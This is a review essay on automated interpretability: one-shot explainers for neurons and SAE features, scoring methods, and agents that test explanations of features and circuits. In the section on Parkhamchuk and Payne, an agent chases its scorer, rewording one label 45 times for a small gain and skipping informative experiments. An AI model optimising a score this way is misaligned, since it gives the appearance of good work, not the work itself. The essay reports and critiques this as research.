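Checking labels by hand is much more expensive than writing them by machine. For vision models, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that having three paid raters check one explanation against every image in a dataset would cost about $600. The raters were also wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, such raters would wrongly report it in about 130 of the other 999. Choosing the images carefully and combining the ratings reduced the cost to around $4 per explanation.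 At that price, people could afford to check a sample of labels, but not millions.

### How much a better explainer helped

Paulo and colleagues varied the explainer and the unit but kept the same scorer, Llama 3.1 70B. The figures here are medians, and the subject model is Gemma 2 9B.

| Unit | Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Llama 70B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Features, dictionary of 16,000 | Llama 70B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
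| Features, dictionary of 131,000 | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Features, dictionary of 131,000 | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Features, dictionary of 131,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Features, dictionary of 131,000 | A person | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Replacing neurons with features from the larger dictionary raised the scores by about 0.15. Replacing the 8B explainer with one almost nine times as large raised them by about 0.05, and replacing that larger explainer with Claude made no clear difference. The gap between neurons and features was even wider when the subject model was Llama 3.1 8B, where the fuzzing score was 0.55 for neurons and 0.81 for features.

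Small changes to the pipeline also had effects of this size. Showing the explainer 40 passages instead of 10 raised fuzzing from 0.73 to 0.76. Choosing passages from the whole range of activation instead of only the top raised it from 0.73 to 0.77, although it made the label much worse for some features. One feature activates on "buffer", "buffs" and "Buffy". The explainer described only the concept of a buffer when shown the top passages, and detection was 0.74. It included the other words when shown randomly chosen passages, which raised detection to 0.93. Another feature responds to leftover food. The top passages gave a good label that scored 0.89, while the random ones gave a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

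The equal scores for Llama 70B, Claude and the person could mean that language models had caught up with people at one-shot labelling by 2024, or that the test could no longer register a better label. Paulo and colleagues had tuned the prompt for Llama, which may have held Claude back. A weak scorer can also lower a good label's score. When an 8B model scored the 70B model's labels, the fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69. EleutherAI's later *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that these scores mix the quality of the label with how interpretable the feature was to begin with.

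Both are probably partly true. Either way, most of the rise in scores since 2023 came from people finding better units and choosing better examples. The person in this comparison also labelled from passages, without running experiments. A harder comparison in 2025 tested EleutherAI's pipeline against an agent and human experts.

### Transluce's trained explainer

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, returned to studying neurons in October 2024 and trained a model specifically to explain them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the part of each layer that contains the neurons. They preferred neurons partly because this avoids having to train SAEs.

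The main idea was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron, the explainer's first five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08 in simulation. In the third attempt, the explainer wrote that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while in two of the low-scoring attempts it wrote something vague about technical terms. The average best score rises with the number of attempts, but each extra attempt adds less.

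To get good descriptions with fewer attempts, the team had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it on the best ones. The trained model wrote 25 descriptions for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. Llama 8B, trained on the results, did slightly better, so the explainer doesn't have to be larger than the subject model.

Simulation on this scale also needed a cheaper simulator, so the team trained another Llama 8B. Descriptions cost $15,951 and simulation $5,174, or about $0.046 per neuron in total. A human expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that rate would need about 27,500 hours to describe one side of every neuron.

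On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers, had the best scores of the four people who tried, and could revise each description after seeing its score. This is a stronger human baseline than most, but the comparison still favours the machine, because it tried 25 descriptions per neuron while the expert tried about three, and because the simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions. With an ordinary Llama 70B as the simulator, the machine scored 0.38 and the expert 0.34, a slightly smaller lead.

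Switching simulators changed the machine's score by 0.23, almost four times the original gap between machine and expert. The difference between OpenAI's average of 0.15 and Transluce's 0.61 therefore doesn't show that explanations became four times as good.

The result also seems to contradict Paulo and colleagues, who found that labels for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were barely better than chance. The choice of test passages probably explains much of the difference. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top-activating passages and five random ones, while Paulo and colleagues drew passages from each neuron's whole activation range. The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can share a clear theme even when those that activate it weakly do not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may miss this weaker activity, and that some neurons that matter for a given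 answer are active at these levels.

### Random networks and effects on output

A good score shows that a label predicts where a feature activates, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*).

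A network with random weights still turns different tokens into different lists of numbers, so an SAE can find a direction for the token "file", and the label "the word 'file'" will score well. Bricken and colleagues had seen such features in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on it. Many of the features responded to a single token. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers couldn't interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training creates richer features. An average score can hide this difference because a trivial feature counts as much as an interesting one.

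Paulo and colleagues also had a random control, but theirs used random directions in a trained model. Labels for those directions scored only 0.55 in fuzzing. SAE features are therefore easier to label than arbitrary directions, but this control can't separate what the model learned from patterns that were already in the text.

One remedy is to look at what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple theme, and its label scored 0.6 in detection. Their intervention score is meant for such cases. A program steers the subject model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, and the model continues a piece of text. A scorer then measures how much more likely the label seems given the steered text:

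score = average of log *p*(label | steered text) − log *p*(label | normal text)

If the label "reputation" has a probability of 0.01 after normal text and 0.04 after steered text, its log probability rises by log 4, or about 1.4. Comparisons are fair only at equal steering strength, because strong enough steering makes the model repeat the same words whatever the prompt, and that repetition is easy to label. SAE features scored higher on this measure than random directions, and many features with poor detection or fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe.

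*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) argued that some features are better described by their effect on a model's output than by the text that activates them. Such descriptions may be more useful for safety. Someone who wants to stop a model from deceiving users needs to know which features cause deceptive answers, and a label based on activating text is only indirect evidence of that.

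### What remains in use, and what people still did

The explainers in these studies are old by the standards of 2026, but one-shot labels were still in use that year. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, was showing labels written by GPT-4o-mini. One of them came from a prompt named after OpenAI's 2023 format of tokens paired with activations, which both Lee and colleagues and Choi and colleagues had improved on. It describes a feature as responding to the word "Description" and adds that this suggests "a focus on descriptive passages". The second part is a guess, and nobody had to test it before the label went online.

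SAEs are still in use, although Google DeepMind made them a lower priority in 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists attempts to use features to steer refusals, improve search and filter training data. There is more doubt about the scores used to evaluate feature labels. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four of these scores, including simulation, detection and fuzzing, on two models and found that choices in the pipeline accounted for most of the variation in the results.

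These pipelines automated two steps of an interpretability project, gathering examples and writing a first hypothesis. Intervention scoring also automated one fixed kind of test. People still decided to use SAEs, chose the layer, dictionary size and text, and judged whether the results mattered. Some of this has since started to change. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, for example, Claude raised an SAE's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, partly with ideas it found in the researcher's code.

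The three base64 features in Anthropic's 4,096-feature dictionary illustrate what one-shot labelling left out. One responds mainly to letters in base64 strings and another to digits, but at first the researchers could find no rule for the third. Then they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They guessed that it responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, and checked by decoding the top examples for all three features. Only this feature's examples contained readable text. An explainer that sees a fixed set of passages might have made the same guess, but it had no way to test it by decoding the strings.

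## Agents that test their own explanations of single components (2023 to 2026)

Interpretability agents are language models with tools for running experiments, so they can test their explanations, which one-shot explainers cannot do. In the simplest design, the agent writes an input, a program runs it through the subject model, and the agent receives the activation of the component it is studying. It can then state a hypothesis, write inputs that should activate the component and others that should not, and revise the hypothesis when the activations don't match its predictions.

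An agent that chooses its own test inputs can separate things that usually occur together. If every passage that activates a feature is a weather report mentioning rain, the right label could be "rain", "weather" or "forecasts", and the passages alone are not enough to choose between them. Testing the sentence "The rain ruined our picnic" would help, because it mentions rain but isn't a forecast. However, the agent learns only about inputs it thinks of trying.

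### FIND and the problem of where to look

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tested such agents on functions whose correct descriptions were known, which isn't the case for real neurons. They wrote over 2,000 small functions, and the agent had to describe each one by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. About 1,000 of the functions work on numbers and 1,000 on strings of letters. The rest imitate parts of a language model. For example, "entity" functions score each word from 0 to 1 for how closely it relates to a hidden concept, much as a neuron might. "Relation" functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital.

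In one run the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 first tested cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house, and only "car" scored highly, at 0.98. It tried other vehicles, guessed that the concept was ground transport, and checked the guess with "motorcycle" (0.95) and "helicopter" (0.001). Its final answer, ground transportation vehicles, was slightly too broad because it includes trains, and "train" had scored only 0.13.

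Sometimes GPT-4 ran a good experiment and misread the result. One numeric function stays near 9.7, drops steeply, and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 tested it on every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs fell from 8.05 at 5 to 0.76 at 8, but GPT-4 wrote that the drop happens between −6 and 0.

The best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It usually identified the overall behaviour but missed exceptions. For example, some functions return each country's capital except on one continent, where they return an error. An agent that tries only France, Canada and Japan will miss an exception for South America. A description that omits an exception can also easily pass the grading. For most descriptions in words, a second model chose which of three examples fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4 passed 82 per cent of these tests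 on string functions, but the code it wrote to reproduce such functions was exactly right for 23 per cent.

Schwettmann and colleagues also compared experimenting with reading a fixed set of ten examples, two of them related to the function. These are the success rates:

| Functions | Explainer | Experiments only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
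| Entities | GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Relations | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 did much worse on entities with experiments alone than with examples alone. The agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which are no help if the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*. Once GPT-4 had the examples, experiments didn't help on entities but helped a good deal on relations. It therefore makes sense for an agent to start from the passages that a one-shot explainer would see, and most later agents do.

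In the table, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by about 0.1 with examples only, and by 0.41 on relations with experiments only. This is early evidence that the explainer's capability matters more when it has to design the experiments, since a better explainer had often made little difference in one-shot labelling. The weakest models in the study, two versions of Llama 2, often made up a function's output instead of running it.

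### MAIA's experiments on image models

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to real networks in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Their agent, MAIA, studies components of image models and writes its experiments as short programs. Researchers were still using it in October 2026, when *AnyBottle* (2026) included the instructions for a compact version. One tool returns the images in a dataset that activate a neuron most strongly. Others create images from a description, edit existing images and measure the neuron's activation on the results. The instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits at a time, and the agent has to conclude after 25 rounds.

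Editing is the most useful of these for separating causes. If a neuron activates on photographs of dogs on grass, the agent can replace the grass with sand without changing the dog.

Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL, the team's laboratory, that the goal was "an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously". *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* reports results comparable to those of human experimenters.

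An independent test was less favorable to MAIA. Oikarinen and colleagues, cited earlier on the cost of human raters, used their cheaper rating method to compare MAIA with four simpler ways of explaining neurons. They tested 100 random neurons from each of two image models. Paid raters marked which images contained the concept in each explanation, and the explanation's score was the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activations across their full range.

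MAIA averaged 0.12, and the other methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. The best one, Linear Explanations, picks a concept from a fixed list to fit the neuron's activations, including weak ones, and runs no experiments. MAIA cost between $0.65 and $1.16 per neuron. On the first attempt, it produced no description for about 30 of the 200 neurons.

Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that MAIA concentrates on images that strongly activate the neuron, and so writes descriptions that are too specific. They also found that its descriptions varied in quality. The raters were not experts, which may have favoured simple concepts. The result also does not rule out that MAIA matches human experimenters, because the comparison included no human-written explanations, and people who concentrate on strong activations might have scored just as low.

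### Two agents that beat one-shot labels

By late 2025 researchers were building agents to explain SAE features in language models. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 in four roles. The explainer reads the ten passages that activate a feature most and proposes four hypotheses. The designer writes a test sentence for each, and the analyser compares the feature's activation with the prediction. Each hypothesis is then accepted, rejected, rewritten, or tested again with a different sentence. When every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, the reviewer combines the accepted ones into a final explanation.

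The tests often narrow a label. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE found that "won't" and "don't" didn't activate the feature, and concluded that it responds to "can't". Another feature responds to locks in computer code, and SAGE checked that the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" doesn't activate it.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with one-shot labels from Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 to write both. They tested ten features from each of 12 layers, four in each of three models. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written by a model from the explanation alone, that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the best of the ten original passages. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on passages held back from the explainer. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative accuracy,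 compared with 0.30 for the one-shot labels, and 0.71 on predictive accuracy, compared with 0.64. SAGE scored higher in every layer on generative accuracy and in all but one on predictive accuracy, where the two methods tied. Ten features per layer is a small sample, but a lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

The larger gain, in generative accuracy, may overstate the improvement, because SAGE develops its explanations by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature, which is almost what generative accuracy tests. Generative accuracy also can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. If a feature responds to both "can't" and "cannot", the label "can't" will still produce sentences that activate it every time. The simulation score does penalise leaving out "cannot", and SAGE's gain on that score was 0.07.

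Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tested a similar loop on many more features. For each hypothesis, their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that should not. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and revises it after seeing which scores were weakest. After up to four rounds, a program orders the one-shot label and all the revisions by their average rank across the seven measures.

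A revised explanation ranked first for 63.5 per cent of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79.2 per cent of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3 per cent of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando see this as a consistent improvement that will grow as language models get better.

These win rates are weaker evidence than they look, because each original label was compared with four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their rankings were random, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly that. Claude's one-shot label won on 10 of the 60 features, where chance predicts 12. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first more often than the revision from any single round. The chance figure could be lower than 80 per cent, since revisions that are nearly copies of each other tend to get similar scores. With four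 identical revisions, it would be 50 per cent. So the win rates don't show whether revising helps on average. The average score before and after revision would be easier to interpret.

Individual cases are more convincing. One feature's one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but missed that the text was informal French. All four revisions identified the informal French. For another feature, hypotheses about computer code and about medical research scored almost equally well, so the agent flagged the feature as polysemantic and reported both hypotheses. With GPT-4o mini, the whole process cost about $0.006 per feature, compared with $0.0002 for a one-shot label.

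### An agent that matched Delphi, and experts who didn't

Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain from an agent, and their study is the most informative about why. They ran it in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. They started with the labels that EleutherAI's Delphi pipeline gave the first 50 features of a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. By their criteria, a good label covers most of the feature's activity in one or two sentences, has clear boundaries, holds up on edge cases, and mentions any clear effect the feature has on the output.

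The researchers judged 19 of the 50 labels faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates a feature when the feature's effect on the next token would have explained it better. Two were wrong, including one that described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or too long. One of those used 89 words for what the researchers put in six: "temporal information in formal event announcements". Because the researchers set the criteria and did the judging, someone else might count a different number, but faults like these are hard to dispute.

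They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with tools for each kind of fault. It could fetch passages from across a feature's full activation range, see which tokens the feature makes more likely, steer the model, and score a draft explanation. The most useful tool tested a hypothesis with inputs that should activate the feature, inputs that should not, pairs of inputs that differ in one element, and inputs designed to break the hypothesis. In one run, sentences about music videos showed that a feature responds to recorded evidence and not to the word "video" in general.

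The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. It did better on some features where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly attributed it to nouns related to television.

For the main comparison, researchers experienced in interpretability also wrote explanations, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and did the scoring. These are the averages over 27 features, in per cent:

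| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

Delphi and the agent each won on 13 of the 27 features, so they are indistinguishable in this comparison. The experts were far behind, although they had the best tools and, in Parkhamchuk and Payne's judgement, wrote the best explanations.

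### Why careful explanations scored worst

For a feature that activates on "so far", Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent in detection. The expert found that the feature also activates on "thus far" and "to date", but an explanation listing all three phrases scored only 59 per cent. Since Delphi's label did so well, nearly all the activating passages in the test must have contained "so far", so a careful reader would have scored about as well with either explanation. Haiku 4.5 probably misapplied the longer one.

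Other explanations lost because they described a feature's effect on the output, whereas detection measures how well an explanation predicts which passages activate the feature. For example, an expert wrote that one feature anticipates a next token related to applications. That explanation scored 55 per cent, and Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 per cent of the features they looked at are of this kind, and that automated methods get all of them wrong.

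Weak activations are a further problem because they make up over 98 per cent of a feature's activations and are much noisier than the top ones. An explanation that covers them therefore needs qualifications. An expert described one feature as responding to grammatical words in nonstandard uses, and this description held up when people tested it by hand. Using it, the scorer answered 30.5 per cent of detection questions correctly, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

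The embedding scores support this account. They measure only closeness in meaning, and the experts scored within two points of the others. The experts' explanations were about the right things, but the scorer couldn't use them to give correct yes-or-no answers.

The agent adapted to the same scorer, which it could run on its own drafts. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's. It had better tools than a one-shot explainer but used them less and less. On one feature it tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2 per cent improvement without running another experiment. It rarely used the steering tool, which was meant to catch the faults that Delphi misses most consistently, because describing a feature's output doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores.

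### A weak agent, a ceiling or messy features

The agent's mistakes explain some of the poor results. Its runs took between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and it lost track of early findings until the researchers gave it a tool for saving notes. It kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started again, and several times it replaced a correct explanation with a worse one. A stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes, although research on circuits has found that autonomy doesn't necessarily help there either. But the agent's mistakes don't explain why the experts did so much worse than Delphi.

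Parkhamchuk and Payne regard the experts' result as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling. If there were a ceiling, I'd expect good explanations to score close together just below it, but they are 16 points apart.

A simple script also tried several labelling strategies on each feature, kept the highest-scoring label, and beat both Delphi and the agent, so higher scores were possible. The result fits better with a score that wrongly ranks short, rough labels above accurate ones. That reading assumes the experts' explanations really were better, which no independent raters checked.

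The features probably limit the scores to some extent. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped features by the share of total activation that came from a feature's most common token. The best score by any method averaged 91.6 per cent where that share was at least half, and 76.7 per cent where it was under a tenth. A feature spread over many different tokens may have no accurate one-sentence description, as is true of many neurons. But each of these groups had only five features, and a scorer that is less accurate on complicated explanations would produce the same decline. If the spread-out features still scored low when a stronger model scored the same explanations, the features would be the more likely cause.

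The result also makes it harder to set a human baseline. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, a person who wrote labels from passages scored the same as the best models. Here, experts who ran experiments scored far below a small model. The two studies used different features and scorers, and the experts were also writing for accuracy, not for the score. Any claim that AI has overtaken people at explaining features depends heavily on which of those goals the people were given.

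### Why the studies disagree

Han and colleagues used a much stronger model, GPT-5, which may account for part of their gain. FIND also found that stronger models made better experimenters. But the choice of measure and layer may matter more. One of the three models that Han and colleagues studied was Gemma 2 2B, with the same family of 16,000-feature dictionaries that Parkhamchuk and Payne used, so the results are unusually easy to compare:

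| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne worked on layer 20. In layer 23, the nearest one here, SAGE improved predictive accuracy by only 0.03. Detection and fuzzing also measure how well an explanation predicts activations, so the two studies nearly agree that an agent adds little or nothing to predictive accuracy in the later layers. Generative accuracy doubled in layer 23, but Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't measure it.

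An agent's experiments may therefore improve explanations in ways that barely change detection and fuzzing scores. Or they may mostly produce narrower labels, which tend to score better on generative accuracy. A small test on the 27 features could show which. A model could write sentences based on the Delphi, agent and expert explanations of each feature, and a program could count how many activate it. To catch labels that are too narrow, people could also use each explanation to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature. If the expert explanations did best on both tests, the problem would be with the automatic scores.

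## Agents that explain circuits and search for features (2025 to 2026)

Automatic scores had ranked careful explanations below crude ones, which was a reason to grade agents against known answers instead. Circuits suit this kind of test because researchers have published component-by-component explanations of several of them. Explaining a circuit is also closer to research than labelling a feature, since the agent has to work out what each component contributes to a task.

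The agents in the two circuit studies below receive a list of the circuit's components and have to say what each one does. Fixed programs can already produce such a list.

### Six published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits from the literature, of 8 to 64 components each. The best known, the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

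The agent studies one component at a time, starting from 20 task prompts. It can check which tokens an attention head attends to, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into next-token probabilities. In each round it interprets the latest results, states several hypotheses and requests new experiments. Claude then groups the components by function, using only the agent's descriptions and the evidence summarised with them. To grade the explanations, GPT-5 decides which of the published descriptions each one matches.

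In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of the IOI circuit. The initial results showed the head attending to the person who wasn't giving anything, for example to Joseph when Gregory was the giver. The agent suggested that the head might attend to the recipient of a gift, to whoever isn't acting, or to a name at a certain position. It then wrote sentences to distinguish between these explanations. "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" involves no gift, and another pair of sentences swapped the order of the names. The agent concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting, and that it doesn't do this for companies. This largely agrees with the published account, which is that the head copies the recipient's name. The agent also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could have tested.

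The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, though not consistently, and Haklay and colleagues describe the agent as competitive with the human analyses. But a one-shot baseline did about as well. A program ran the same kinds of experiment on ten of the prompts, with randomly chosen patches, and Claude Opus 4.1 explained the results in a single pass. Letting the agent choose its own experiments made no consistent difference to the scores.

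This may be partly because the grading is coarse. For each circuit, the judge chooses among two to seven published descriptions. The circuit for years has only two, one for the attention heads that find the starting year and one for the MLP layers that raise the probability of later years. A rough explanation is enough for the judge to choose the right description, so a more exact explanation doesn't score higher.

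### Errors in the published explanations

Some of the agent's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the literature. The published analysis of the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M labels head 6 in layer 2 a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples from a large text collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them. That is much more often than it would be for a head with no preference, and the head may behave more consistently on IOI sentences than on general text, but "previous-token head" is at best an incomplete description.

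A larger example comes from a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The published analysis classes 40 of its heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the queried box. In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time, and one did so 2 per cent of the time. An agent that described that head accurately would lose marks when graded against the published analysis.

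### Memorised findings

Published answers may also be in the agent's training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it search the web or run experiments. It gave the layer and number of each of the three heads that copy the recipient's name, and did the same for most of the other groups of heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

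This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never wrote during its analysis that it recognised the task, mostly used its own terms, and still got some heads wrong. However, one of the baseline's explanations used the original paper's phrase "name mover".

For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it had no specific information but guessed an algorithm much like the published one. The algorithm isn't difficult to guess, because a model completing "Box Z contains the" has to find the earlier mention of Box Z and copy the object next to it. An agent can therefore give a correct high-level description by thinking about the task, without any evidence from inside the model.

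To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

corrupted result = (1 − *α*) × original + *α* × shuffled

If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the correct name, then at *α* = 0.7 that name keeps about 0.24 and a random token receives about 0.56. A single prompt would be misleading, but the random token changes from prompt to prompt, so someone comparing ten prompts could still find the pattern.

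On the IOI circuit, both the agent and the baseline scored nearly as well as before with moderate noise, but much worse once *α* was above 0.7. If Claude had only been repeating the published findings from memory, even complete noise would have made little difference. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't explain the scores. It could still have helped Claude choose between hypotheses when the evidence was unclear, and it would be no help on a circuit that nobody has studied.

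### Grading by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what information it passes on. A program swaps each set separately and measures the change in the next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence *D*. The distance between two heads is

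distance = ½ × (√*D*(attention weights swapped) + √*D*(output weights swapped))

A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The usual measure of this is the silhouette score. If *a* is a head's average distance to the others in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. A head that is 0.2 from its own group and 0.4 from the next one scores 0.5. Negative scores mean that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages for five of the circuits:

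| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups are clearly better than the agent's on three of the five circuits, so the agent looks less competitive here than in the matching test. It also does no better than the baseline, leading on two circuits and trailing on three. This test checks how a system groups heads but not how it describes them, and a system that had memorised the published groups would score as well as the experts did. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept.

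### Circuits built from known programs

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, dealt with both problems by using circuits whose explanations are known by construction. They took 84 small transformers from the existing InterpBench collection. To make such a model, researchers write a short program, compile it into a transformer, and then train a more natural-looking model that keeps each step of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to their programs and described what each one does. They left out the collection's two IOI models because agents might have memorised that circuit.

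One of the 84 models outputs, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component marks each x, and another averages the marks. The agent receives five input-output examples and the list of components. It has to describe each component, give each one of five tags (here "indicator" and "aggregator"), and explain what the whole model does.

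The agent, HyVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), writes and runs code to observe a component. It then states a hypothesis, plans an intervention to test it, runs the test and decides whether to keep the hypothesis. It can try up to three hypotheses per component. HyVE receives the tags only at the end, so they can't influence its hypotheses.

| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Role descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran |
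|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are tagged "mapper" and an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44 per cent of the time. The task descriptions are also a weak test of interpretability, because an agent can often work out the task from the five examples. The role descriptions are the most relevant measure, and no model scored above 0.59 on them, although the average circuit has only two components. Two language models graded each description and the researchers kept the lower grade, so these scores may be slightly too low.

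### Where HyVE fails

To locate the failures, human raters scored separate steps of HyVE's work on 17 components, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini averaged 1.94 for forming hypotheses that followed from HyVE's observations. They scored lower for planning experiments that would really test those hypotheses, with GPT-5.4 at 1.71, Gemini at 1.41 and Claude at 1.24.

One of the models detects spam keywords, and HyVE hypothesized that a component does this by combining features from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the component at the spam words and disable one neuron. That might show that the component matters, but it can't show that the component uses earlier tokens.

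GPT-5.4 made the best plans, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without error, compared with 93 per cent for Claude, whose plans were weaker. Most errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions that were off by one because of the marker at the start of the text. Khan and colleagues suggest that simpler tools would prevent some of these. Better coding models probably would too, so this weakness may not last. Simpler tools won't fix plans that test the wrong claim, because those are failures of judgement.

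These ratings suggest that the agents are weaker at testing hypotheses than at generating them. They don't show that HyVE's hypotheses were correct, because a hypothesis got full marks if the observations supported it, and plausible explanations are easy to produce, as Sharkey and colleagues had warned.

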